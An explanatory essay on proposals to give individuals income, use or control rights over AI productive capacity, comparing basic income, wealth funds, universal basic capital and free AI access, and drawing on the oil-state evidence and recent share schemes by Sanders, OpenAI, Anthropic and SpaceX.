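# Giving individuals enforceable control over AI productive capacity

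## Income, ownership and control

If AI systems come to do most of the work people are now paid to do, most people will need another source of income. Governments could tax the companies that run the AI and send everyone money. They could also give people a stake in AI productive capacity, meaning the chips, data centres, robots and models used to produce goods and services with AI. A person with such a stake, called a holder, has a claim, which is a recognised right to income from some of that capacity, to the use of it, or to a say over it. The operator is the company or public body that physically runs the machines. As of early December 2026, no country gives individuals enforceable control over AI productive capacity, and no government appears to be piloting such a scheme, though a few governments and companies have begun or promised programmes that resemble part of it.

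When a machine takes over a job, ownership helps determine who receives the money that used to be paid in wages. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines labour as human mental and physical effort, and capital as including money, factories and data centres. AI labour is work done by AI systems that an employer would otherwise have paid a person to do. When a firm replaces a bookkeeper with an AI system, some of her former wage may reach customers as lower prices, and the rest goes to the owners of the firm, the model and the chips.

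### One person under five arrangements

Suppose the bookkeeper, Ana, has no savings and little prospect of another job. Her income and her power to change it depend on which of five arrangements her country ends up with. The five come from *Controlling the capital after AGI*, by Trammell and Ho (2026) of the research group Epoch AI, which ranks the main proposals for sharing wealth after artificial general intelligence (AI and robots able to do nearly any job) by how much control over capital each gives to individuals.

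Charity ranks lowest. Ana receives whatever the owners of the machines choose to give her. She can decide how to spend it, but the donors can stop when they like. Trammell and Ho describe a "philanthropic equilibrium" in which robot owners make a yearly gift to everyone else because their cooperation with one another happens to depend on it. A shock or a renegotiation among the owners could end this arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. Large gifts are nonetheless under way. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval, and said that the fund might explore "direct distributions to specific populations". Anthropic would also choose who receives the money, because the fund is its wholly owned subsidiary.

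A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Ana can spend it as she likes and count on it for as long as the law stands. She influences the machines by voting for legislators, who tax and regulate the companies that do business in the country and can also cut or end her payment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called on governments to fund a basic income by taxing AI companies or raising capital gains tax if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers (Hogg, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*). Ana could buy shares with her payment, so Trammell and Ho compare the choice between giving people cash and giving them capital to the older choice between cash and food stamps.

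Ana's country might instead set up a sovereign wealth fund, a fund of assets that the state owns, and pay her a dividend from it. The state could then influence AI companies as a shareholder as well as through legislation, and it would still collect dividends if a company moved abroad. Ana would still have only her vote in elections, and the government could redirect the money. More than 100 sovereign wealth funds exist, in 67 countries, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders' New AI Bill Would Pay Americans $1,000 a Year*. Few of them pay individuals. Alaska's fund does, and the Marshall Islands' fund has more recently started to, according to *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*, by the campaign group Equal Right. Norway spends the proceeds of its fund on public services. A fund holding shares in AI companies is still a proposal in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders argues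 for one in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* and quotes OpenAI and Anthropic in favour of public funds with a stake in AI.

Universal basic capital means giving everyone income-earning assets, such as shares. Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, present it as a way to foster "an ownership stake for all" in AI. Ana now holds the shares in her own name. She receives dividends directly and, if the shares carry votes, can vote at shareholders' meetings, all without going through an official. But the directors can decide to pay no dividend, larger shareholders can outvote her, and a government can tax the shares heavily or seize them.

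Trammell and Ho offer "UBC + kill switches", where UBC stands for universal basic capital, as an illustration of control taken to its limit. Ana owns actual equipment and receives what it earns. A device on the equipment lets her direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. To stop her, somebody would have to seize the machine or defeat the device, because a shareholders' vote or an official's order would not be enough. The attraction is that she gains leverage, since switching off a machine works somewhat like a strike. Trammell and Ho grant that the idea might sound cartoonish, and that a badly designed switch on critical infrastructure would carry immense risks.

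### More than one kind of control

The ranking is useful, but Trammell and Ho caution against reading it as a single scale. A democratically run state fund that votes its shares aggressively might give citizens more influence over companies than scattered private shareholdings would.

If the 100 million people of a country were to hold half the votes in an AI company, a state fund holding all of those votes could defeat any resolution that needs a majority. If the votes were instead divided equally among the people, each person would have one two-hundred-millionth of the company's votes, and their combined influence would depend on how many of them voted the same way.

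The fund's influence, however, belongs to whoever governs the country. Trammell and Ho hedge on this, writing that such funds give more control to the citizenry "or at least the state". If the government comes to regard people like Ana as a burden, it can vote the fund's shares against her interests, and she has no portion of her own to withdraw or vote differently. So a proposal can give citizens substantial collective control while leaving each of them little they can do without anyone's permission. A basic income gives citizens less collective control than either a fund or private shares, which Trammell and Ho regard as unambiguous.

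Many actual proposals also mix these arrangements. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, has publicised a plan for California to seed a wealth fund in which every resident over 18 would own shares. A fund's managers, rather than its shareholders, usually vote the company shares it holds. Noema's *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around* describes a plan further removed from direct ownership, in which the government could require public companies above a certain size to give 2% of their value in shares each year to a sovereign wealth fund. The fund would own those shares, while every adult American who votes in elections would own a "synthetic security", an account whose value follows the stock market and which they would have to leave untouched for at least 20 years.

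### The right to the income and the right to decide

These variants differ in which rights come with the asset. An income right is the right to receive what an asset earns, and a control right is the right to decide how it is used. Ordinary shares usually bundle the two, but company law allows founders to separate them by issuing shares with no votes or with different numbers of votes. Trammell and Ho add that lawyers could design other structures, such as one that lets minority shareholders veto certain changes to company policy.

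The closest real example of giving people AI-related shares in their own names is a plan that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, announced in November 2026. SpaceX said it would put one newly issued share into every active Trump Account, a type of tax-advantaged investment account for children that the United States created in 2025. Musk has promised to match each share from his own holdings. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, valued the two shares at about $255 per child, and the whole gift at nearly $18 billion if all of the nearly 70 million accounts qualify. SpaceX has not said whether accounts that no parent has yet claimed will qualify.

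The donated shares are Class A, with one vote each. SpaceX has about 8.25 billion Class A shares and 5.33 billion Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, so 140 million donated shares would amount to roughly 1% of the company and 0.2% of the votes. Musk would keep about four-fifths of the votes. The children would gain a small right to income, but too few votes to matter even if every family voted the same way.

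The pledge also fits two of the five arrangements, since it is charity until the shares arrive and ownership afterwards. Musk has said that he will give another share every year, but neither he nor the company has explained how that would work, and a post on X does not give a child grounds to sue for next year's share.

### A right to use

Trammell and Ho's ranking leaves out universal basic compute, which means giving everyone an allotment of compute (computing power for training or running AI) or of AI use, rather than money or shares. People measure compute in chips, chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or the number of operations performed. A holder might use her allotment to run an AI system that does paid work, or to ask it for legal or medical advice.

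Several writers treat access to AI as close to a public entitlement. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, fears that justice and opportunity in the United States will go to whoever has the largest AI budget, and wants Congress to intervene. Chen (2026), in *Access to Generative AI*, observes that access to a new technology often begins as a privilege and becomes a right once people cannot take part in society without it, and examines whether generative AI is following that path. In South Korea, the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, has said that AI should be a basic right, as Bahk (2026) reported in *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*.

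South Korea has also gone furthest in practice. Its "AI for Everyone" project will let anyone in the country use AI free and without usage limits, according to Koh (2026), in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*. Teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao built the services, which are due to launch on 15 December 2026, as The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reported. They include general chatbots and agents that connect to government systems. The science minister told the cabinet that the technology would be almost 90% as good as some foreign companies' paid services, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026).

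This would be a real benefit to a Korean Ana, and it would serve a public purpose, since Koh mentions the worry that foreign companies could raise their fees or end their service. But she would own no chips, receive no share of the operators' profits and have no vote on what the models do. The programme runs through 2030 (Stan, 2026, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*), and the government of the day will decide what follows. President Lee Jae-myung has floated a "data dividend" for people who share records of how they use the services, but that would pay them for their data rather than give them a return on capital they own.

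Other programmes are narrower. Malta will give residents who complete an AI literacy course a year of ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid chatbot, but OpenAI will operate the service throughout. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* puts the number eligible at about 574,000. Britain does provide compute, but to companies that apply for it rather than to individuals. The Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million hours on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

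People can have AI hardware in their homes without controlling it, just as they can own shares in a company without having a vote. SPAN, a San Francisco start-up, plans a 100-home trial this year in which homeowners host small units full of Nvidia chips, according to Ars Technica's *The newest AI boom pitch* (2026). In exchange, SPAN offers backup batteries and subsidised electricity and internet access. The household is more like a landlord than an owner of the chips who can decide what they compute.

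### Four questions about any claim

Whether a claim would do for Ana what its supporters hope depends on four things.

Claims on AI productive capacity differ partly in what they cover, which might be a company, a fund holding many companies, a number of chip-hours, a finished AI service or a particular machine. These claims would fare very differently if one AI company collapsed or if chips became much cheaper.

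It also matters whether the holder can sell her claim. A claim is inalienable if she cannot sell it, give it away or pledge it against a loan. A scheme can instead impose a waiting period, as the 20-year accounts in Noema's plan would. Families generally cannot sell shares donated to a child's Trump Account for five years or until the account's childhood period ends, whichever comes first. Even with a basic income, Trammell and Ho suggest that a government might restrict borrowing against future payments, as American law already does for Social Security, to keep people from leaving themselves poor later.

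A legislature might repeal the claim, or a government might confiscate it. Holders can also lose the benefit of a claim while keeping the title. This happens through capture, which means gaining effective control of other people's claims without formally buying them, for instance by collecting the votes of inattentive holders.

The last question is whether the holder can make the operator obey. A shareholder with a grievance goes to court, so her remedy depends on how well the court works. Some proposals would add technical means of enforcement, such as cryptographic keys and trusted hardware. A cryptographic key is a secret number, infeasible to guess, that lets its holder sign instructions or unlock data. Trusted hardware is a chip built to keep data hidden from its operator and to prove what software it is running. Together, they could in principle make a machine in an operator's building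 carry out only instructions that Ana had signed, though the operator would still control the building and the power supply.

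## Why a guaranteed income might not be enough

Suppose the government pays Ana, the bookkeeper whose job an AI system took over, a basic income that comfortably covers her rent, food and medical care. She may still have reason to worry that a later government might cut it. While she worked, her employer lost money if she went on strike, and the state collected tax on her wages. Once machines do the work, she can still vote and protest, but no business stops running if she stays at home. Several writers argue that votes and protests would then slowly lose their force, which would make a payment that depends on them less secure than it looks.

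### How work gave people leverage

Governments have historically needed large numbers of people to run the economy, pay taxes and fight wars. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly to argue that this need pushed rulers to share power. Rulers had reason to build schools if they wanted skilled workers, and to extend political rights if they wanted motivated soldiers. Industrialisation strengthened workers' position further. Trammell and Ho note that crowded cities and mass literacy made it easier for large groups to strike if the authorities refused them representation.

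Companies needed people too. Drago and Laine (2025) point out in *The Intelligence Curse* that a firm short of talent has to offer better pay and benefits, because its employees can leave for a rival or start one. Workers benefited from this without having to threaten anyone. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit influence, such as voting, from the implicit influence people have because institutions cannot function without them. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence may matter more, and that people find it hard to appreciate because no society has yet been without it.

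Full automation could remove this leverage without anyone repealing a right. The government could fund itself from AI companies' profits, and use AI to monitor the population and autonomous machines to police it. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored voters would no longer risk a general strike or a mutiny. Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment because it requires no sudden seizure of power by AI systems or anyone else.

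Governments and companies that earn their money from AI would get little return from investing in people, and so would tend to stop doing it. Drago and Laine call this incentive the intelligence curse. They would take it as evidence that the curse had begun if taxes on AI companies came to supply a share of rich countries' government revenue similar to oil's share in oil-producing states. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, corporate taxes of all kinds supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

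A basic income would solve Ana's shortage of money but make her dependent on the government, which used to depend partly on taxes from people like her. Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to fix the economy in this way shifts the burden onto the state just as officials have less reason to care what citizens think. With little to lose, a government could then delay payments to punish a troublesome district, or attach conditions to them.

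A guaranteed income could become too small even if nobody cut it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities more expensive even as the economy as a whole grew richer. A fixed sum would then buy less each year. Trammell and Ho avoid this problem by imagining a basic income set at a given percentage of national income, which would grow with the economy, though somebody would still have to defend that percentage.

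Drago and Laine think competition between countries would make this harder, because a government that taxed AI companies to pay for a basic income might fall behind one that did not. They use ancient warfare as an example of how new technology can change who holds power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could fight with bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron later allowed rulers to arm a much larger part of the population, and power spread more widely. The worry is that AI and robots would concentrate power, more as bronze did.

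This argument depends heavily on automation being nearly complete. While employers still need many workers, those workers can strike, and they have time to write protections into law. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of disempowerment scenarios, points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts also assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. A political backlash might slow automation well before workers lost their leverage.

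The case against relying on an income does not by itself justify ownership, because a parliament that could cancel Ana's basic income could probably cancel her shares too. Drago and Laine put most of their hope in technology that keeps people economically useful, because they doubt that institutional remedies alone would last. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process they describe.

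### The comparison with oil states

No country has automated most of its work, so the closest evidence comes from countries whose governments rely largely on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states. Oil brings in a lot of money but employs few people, and a ruler who sells it can keep taxes low, buy off potential opponents and pay for a larger security force. If the bargaining argument is right, such rulers should find it easier to avoid sharing power.

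*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001), an influential early study, used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether a country's reliance on oil exports predicted how democratic it would be five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. It controlled for average income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and how democratic the country had been to begin with. The effect was large, and in the model a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points because of its oil alone.

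Two of Ross's other results matter for the comparison with AI. Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect to oil, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the bargaining argument, since farming employs many more people for the same export earnings. Oil also did much less damage in richer countries. In Ross's model, a discovery worth $10 billion a year lowered the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. He saw no discernible harm from large discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States.

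The weakness of this design is that oil countries may differ from others in ways the data do not capture. Many are on the Arabian Peninsula, for instance, and adding a separate term for that region cut Ross's estimate of the oil effect by about 60%. A stricter method, called fixed effects, compares each country only with itself at other times, which removes the influence of anything about the country that stays constant. Ross reported in a footnote that the oil effect was no longer statistically significant when he used this method.

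Haber and Menaldo's challenge, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), used that stricter comparison. They assembled data going back to 1800 to follow countries before and after they came to rely on natural resources, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries individually and concluded that resources had helped democracy or made no difference in 45 of them.

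In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) then reanalysed the same data and argued that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised their oil industries or renegotiated the contracts, and began to collect the money themselves. Andersen and Ross found no strong evidence of a curse before this change and a pronounced one after about 1980, even with fixed effects. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with significant oil income became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, they did so at less than half the rate of other countries.

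Their reply to the review of 53 countries is also persuasive. Many of those countries became more democratic, but so did much of the world, and countries without oil moved further toward democracy. Haber and Menaldo had no comparison group that would have shown this.

Later work mostly supports a narrower claim than Ross's original one. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, report that researchers still disagree about whether a political resource curse exists, but that there is substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian governments. The effect may also be reversible. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* follows 36 countries past peak oil production and reports that their governments became more accountable as output fell.

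If Ana lives in a democracy, the most relevant study for her is *The Political Resource Curse* by Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014). They used data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and found that greater resource dependence made autocracies less likely to become democracies, but had no appreciable effect on whether existing democracies survived. They suggest that citizens of countries such as Norway and Canada had gained the means to monitor and punish their leaders before the oil money arrived. Guyana is a more recent example. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll found that an enormous oil discovery had not transformed the country's politics in the way the curse predicts.

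The oil evidence gives some support to the idea that leaders who do not need their citizens' money are slower to grant them power, but it does not support the prediction that established democracies would collapse once AI companies paid most of the taxes. This is only partly reassuring, because few democracies have depended on oil as much as Kuwait does. In the mid-1990s, fuel exports equalled about 13% of national income in Norway and 46% in Kuwait. Norway also still needed its citizens to teach, nurse, build and serve in the army. A fully automated state would not need its citizens for this work, and no state in history has been in that position.

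These studies also measure democracy, but Ana's immediate concern is whether her payments continue, and an undemocratic government may still pay generously. Drago and Laine cite research by Eibl and Hertog finding that credible threats of revolt led most Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, to build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would protect people from an AI-equipped state, which could detect a revolt early and put it down with drones.

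In Andersen and Ross's study, oil began to hold back democracy when the profits started going to governments. A basic income funded by a heavy tax on AI companies would also send money through the government, as would a sovereign wealth fund. Shares owned by individuals from the start would leave less of it in officials' hands. It is reasonable to infer from the oil evidence that individual ownership would be less of a threat to democracy, though none of these studies compares it with public ownership.

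### Depending on someone else's goodwill

Some philosophers and economists would object to Ana's position even if nobody ever cut her payment. James Meade, a British economist, made a version of this objection in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He feared that automation would send a growing share of income to the owners of property and leave many people working as their servants. He thought that a welfare state, which taxes the rich and pays the poor, left the ownership of property too unequal. Property gives its owner security and bargaining strength as well as an income. Someone with savings can turn down a bad offer and live on her capital for a while, and Meade thought this made her more independent of public officials as well as of employers.

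The American philosopher John Rawls took up the term "property-owning democracy" for a society in which most people have substantial property. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he contrasted it with welfare-state capitalism, which lets a small group own most productive assets and tops up the incomes of those who end up with too little. Rawls objected that the small group would also control much of political life. He wanted to spread ownership widely from the start, so that citizens could manage their own affairs and deal with one another as equals. He thought a democratic form of socialism might also achieve this, so his argument does not rule out public ownership.

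Rawls counted education and trained skills, along with property, among the productive assets that a society should spread widely. Education and skills would lose much of their economic value if AI could do nearly any job. Schools could then no longer give most people a productive asset, so Rawls's proposal would have to rely entirely on spreading ownership of property such as shares, land or machines.

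Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere in her life at will, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases every day, but only because the master allows it. On this view, Ana is not fully free if an official can stop her income at his discretion, however generous and reliable he is.

Pettit's argument does not settle the choice between an income and capital. He has himself defended a basic income because it would help people refuse domineering employers. His test is whether anyone can withdraw Ana's means of living at will. A basic income written into the constitution, with courts willing to enforce it, might leave her less exposed than a few shares in a company whose founder holds most of the votes and decides whether to pay a dividend. The philosophical case is therefore for security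 against arbitrary decisions. Ownership is one way to provide that security, and its effectiveness depends on the terms.

### Rich countries already support people who do not work

Trammell and Ho call the bargaining worry understandable but possibly "too fatalistic". Nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour employers do not value highly, including disabled people, the destitute and above all the elderly. They write that no law of nature prevents this from continuing indefinitely.

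Trammell and Ho also explain how such payments could last without any threat from the recipients. Today, a rich citizen who cheats on his taxes faces a legal system funded by other taxpayers, who keep paying partly because the same system would punish them if they stopped. Robot owners could likewise sustain a basic income by enforcing contributions on one another. Trammell and Ho accept that people might want something firmer, because this arrangement could break down much as yearly gifts from robot owners could.

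Pensions are weaker evidence for this reply than they appear, because most pensioners used to work and most workers expect to become pensioners. A worker who votes to protect pensions is partly protecting herself. The owners of an automated economy would not expect to live on Ana's basic income one day. Support for people severely disabled since birth is a better example, because they never had any labour to withhold and rich countries support them anyway. But they are a small part of the population, and supporting them costs taxpayers far less than supporting nearly everybody would.

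However, if almost everyone lived on a basic income, almost every voter would want to keep it, and no party could win a fair election by promising to abolish it. The disagreement then depends on whether elections would still bind the people in charge. If they would, Trammell and Ho's reply is strong. The finding that oil has not brought down established democracies supports this reply, but the bargaining argument is about a government that has also stopped needing human soldiers and officials, and there is no precedent for that.

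### Cash to buy capital, or capital itself

Trammell and Ho's second reply is that even if owning capital would make Ana safer, the government need not choose it for her. It could give her cash and let her buy bonds, shares with or without votes, or something more tangible, such as a family farm. She could also buy no capital and trust that the next payment will arrive. People differ in how much risk they can bear and how far they trust the state, and cash lets each of them choose accordingly.

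The strength of this argument depends on when she gets the money. Suppose her basic income is $20,000 a year. At a return of 5%, she would need $400,000 of capital to replace it. If she saved a tenth of each payment at the same return, she would have about $11,000 after five years and $66,000 after twenty. If the government stopped paying in the sixth year, she would have roughly half a year's income saved. If the state instead gave her $400,000 of shares at the start, a later government would have to take them from her, which is more conspicuous than not renewing a payment.

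But this is an advantage of paying early, and a state could also pay cash early. A lump sum of $400,000 would let Ana buy the same shares herself. The case for giving people capital instead needs a reason to think that she, or people in general, would do worse with the money. Trammell and Ho give three such reasons.

A guaranteed income might not be enough if people save too little or invest badly, perhaps because they are used to being able to earn a living and trusting the state to look after them. This is plausible, and mistakes would be harder to repair than they are today, because someone who lost her savings could not go back to work to rebuild them. But giving people shares would do little to solve this problem if they could sell them immediately, so the argument supports restricting sales at least as much as it supports giving people capital. A government could also address part of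 the concern by putting the income into a diversified fund unless the recipient asked for cash.

Trammell and Ho suggest that concentrated ownership could harm everyone, particularly in a world of self-replicating autonomous drones, where the wealthiest might turn their resources into political power. Widespread ownership might then protect owners' neighbours as well as the owners themselves. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protects a whole community from oppression by the state.

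This seems the best of the three reasons, because it applies even if everybody manages money sensibly. Ana's holding would be far too small to affect the balance of power, so she has little reason to give up a better flat or a safer investment to keep it. If everyone reasons this way, ownership becomes concentrated even though most people would have preferred that it didn't. A government can overcome that problem by providing the capital directly. But this reason only justifies claims that come with some real control, because non-voting shares would spread the income without changing who holds power.

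Because of economies of scale, the state might be able to provide control over capital more cheaply than individuals could buy it, as it does with public transport and policing. Some private companies accept only large investors, and small owners find it hard to coordinate their votes. Trammell and Ho suggest that managing small owners' wealth might become a natural monopoly, a service that a single provider can supply most cheaply. They add that the state could probably fit machines with owner-controlled off switches faster than millions of shareholders could demand them, although it is uncertain whether such a switch could replace the strike.

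The investment part of this argument is weaker where AI companies sell shares to the public, since index funds already give small investors cheap access to them. Where that part does hold, it favours a sovereign wealth fund over individual ownership. A state fund would spare Ana the cost and trouble of investing but leave her dependent on officials again, which was the original worry. A government could keep some of the savings without that dependence by letting a common manager invest the money while each person held a separate account in her own name, with a right to move it elsewhere.

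## Giving people shares in AI companies

A share in an AI company is the most familiar kind of capital that a government or a donor could put in Ana's name. It gives her the right to sell it, along with any dividends and votes. The right to sell matters a great deal because fast-growing companies tend to spend their profits on expansion instead of paying dividends, so a shareholder who wants money has to find a buyer. If Ana's share pays no dividend and she cannot sell it, it adds to her wealth on paper but gives her no money for rent.

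Six prominent proposals divide these rights in different ways, and only two of them would clearly put shares in people's own names.

| Proposal | Who would hold the shares | Who would vote them | Who could sell them | What an individual could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund (Sam Altman, 2021) | A national fund, which would pass shares on to every adult each year | Presumably each adult, once she has them | Each adult, once she has them | Ownership of the shares already in her account |
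| Public wealth fund (OpenAI, April 2026) | A national fund | Undecided | Undecided | Nothing until a law sets a payment |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund (Sanders, June 2026) | A trust fund in the US Treasury | A seven-member commission | Nobody | At most, a payment that Congress has set |
| 5% stake in OpenAI (reported July 2026) | The US government | Undecided | Undecided | Nothing |
| Public Benefit Fund (Anthropic, October 2026) | Anthropic's own subsidiary | Nobody, while the subsidiary holds them | Anthropic's board | Nothing |
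| SpaceX shares (Musk, October 2026) | Each eligible child's Trump Account | Whoever acts for the child, until she is 18 | The account holder, after a waiting period | Ownership of the shares already in her account, and any dividend SpaceX declares |

### From a yearly share-out to a government stake

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed the American Equity Fund in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Each year, large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and owners of private land would pay it 2.5% of their land's value in cash. Every citizen over 18 would receive dollars and shares from the fund each year to use as they liked. Altman estimated that after a decade each of 250 million adults would receive about $13,500 a year, assuming that American companies and land roughly doubled in value.

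The fund would give Ana shares each year, and she could sell them to pay that year's bills even if the companies paid no dividends. If most people did that, wealthier investors would end up with most of the shares and the votes attached to them. Altman did want to stop people from selling or borrowing against their future distributions, and suggested that the government make such contracts unenforceable.

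OpenAI's more recent proposal is vaguer. In April 2026 the company published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which suggests a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (quoted in Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*). *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* (Small, 2026) reports that AI companies would supply part of the money and the fund would pay citizens directly. A stake in growth could mean a share that Ana could vote and sell, an account whose value follows the market, or just a yearly cheque that she could only wait for.

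In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed giving the US government 5% of OpenAI, as part of a wider arrangement in which the government would own 5% of each leading AI developer. In *A Share of the Rent*, Cellini (2026) put the OpenAI stake at $42.6 billion, based on a valuation of $852 billion. That is about $125 for each American. If the government paid out 5% of the stake's value every year, each person would get about $6 a year. As of late October, Cellini had found no reports that the idea had moved forward.

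President Trump has also talked about AI companies giving "pieces" of themselves to the public, Roll Call reported, but it is unclear which body would hold them. He called for an American sovereign wealth fund in a February 2025 executive order. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*).

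### The Sanders bill

Senator Sanders's bill goes much further, and his office has published more detail about it than is available for any of the other funds. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of AI companies, payable in shares within 90 days. According to his office's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would cover firms that take in at least $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, other AI computing infrastructure or advanced robotics.

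*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a fund initially worth an estimated $7 trillion that would pay out 5% a year. That would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans, which is not enough for Ana to live on. To pay everyone the $20,000 basic income imagined earlier, the fund would have to be almost twenty times as large.

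The fund also probably could not pay $350 billion. The bill would forbid it to sell its shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends, although he acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. Companies generally pay the same dividend on every share, so they would have to pay out $700 billion in total to send $350 billion to a fund that owned half of them. That is 5% of their market value, while large American companies have recently paid less than 2% on average. If the companies paid 1.5%, the fund would receive $105 billion a year, or about $310 a person.

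Ana might receive only part of this as cash. The fund would pay its dividend to the Treasury for direct payments and "other measures" to raise living standards, such as health care, education and housing. If the government spent half on services, her cheque would be half as large. The summary mentions no account in her name or fixed sum for each person, so she would have no grounds to sue for $1,000 unless Congress gave her a right to it.

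The votes would go to the Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would nominate its seven members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Apart from the chair and vice chair, each would represent an interest or a field of expertise: labour, the management of large funds, AI safety, privacy or public safety. Ana could influence the commission only by voting for the politicians who choose it.

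The commission would have substantial voting power over the companies. The bill would take shares "in exact proportion" to those outstanding, which appears to mean half of every class, including the shares with extra votes that founders use to keep control. Musk has about 82% of the votes at SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. If the tax applied to SpaceX as it stands, his share of the votes would fall to about 41% and the commission would have half. It could then block any proposal that needed a majority of the votes, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one.

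But the commission could vote against Ana's interest in the income. Its members would have to promote worker welfare, the fund's solvency, public safety, fair competition and the environment. Sanders has said they could stop decisions likely to cause widespread job losses. A bookkeeper who still has her job would welcome that, but Ana has already lost hers and might prefer that the companies automate faster and pay larger dividends. She would have no vote of her own to express that preference.

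Roll Call judged the bill, now numbered S.4825, unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, but bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. He has said that in January he will reintroduce a different AI bill, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*), but Trump could veto either bill.

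### Gifts from Anthropic and SpaceX

The two corporate schemes are closer to happening, partly because neither needs a new law. Anthropic announced on 18 October that it would commit 5% of its shares to its Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Eight days later, it told regulators that it had already contributed 846,840,960 shares. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compared the two documents and found no mention of a stockholder vote in the second.

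Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after the company sold them to investors at $83 each, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). At that price, the fund's holding is worth about $70 billion, or roughly $200 for each American if Anthropic chose to divide it equally. The board may add up to 2% more of the company to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone. The first milestone would be $124.50, and the price would have to close above it on at least 90 of 120 trading days.

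According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the fund's shares are Class N, which have no votes. They generally convert to Class A shares, which have one vote each, when the holder transfers them to an unaffiliated third party. So if Anthropic gave the shares themselves to the public, people would probably gain votes the fund lacks. Those votes could not change much, because a company set up by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust of financially disinterested people elects most of the directors.

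For now, Anthropic's board decides where the fund's money goes, and it may sell the shares or give them away. Anthropic has said it will publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months. Ana has no right to any of the money or shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest against shareholders' profits. But Delaware, where it is incorporated, lets only shareholders sue over how the directors strike that balance. At a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

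SpaceX's gift would put shares directly into people's accounts, though Ana is too old to receive any. Musk made his original promise in October, before the company joined in. On 6 December he wrote that he hoped SpaceX would begin distributing its shares "within a week or so". According to Tronco (2026), in *Elon Musk urges parents to claim their kids' Trump Accounts*, Musk's own shares will follow in June 2027, when an agreement not to sell his stock expires. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, and her husband are giving more than 2 million further shares, starting with children aged 11 to 17 in lower-income areas.

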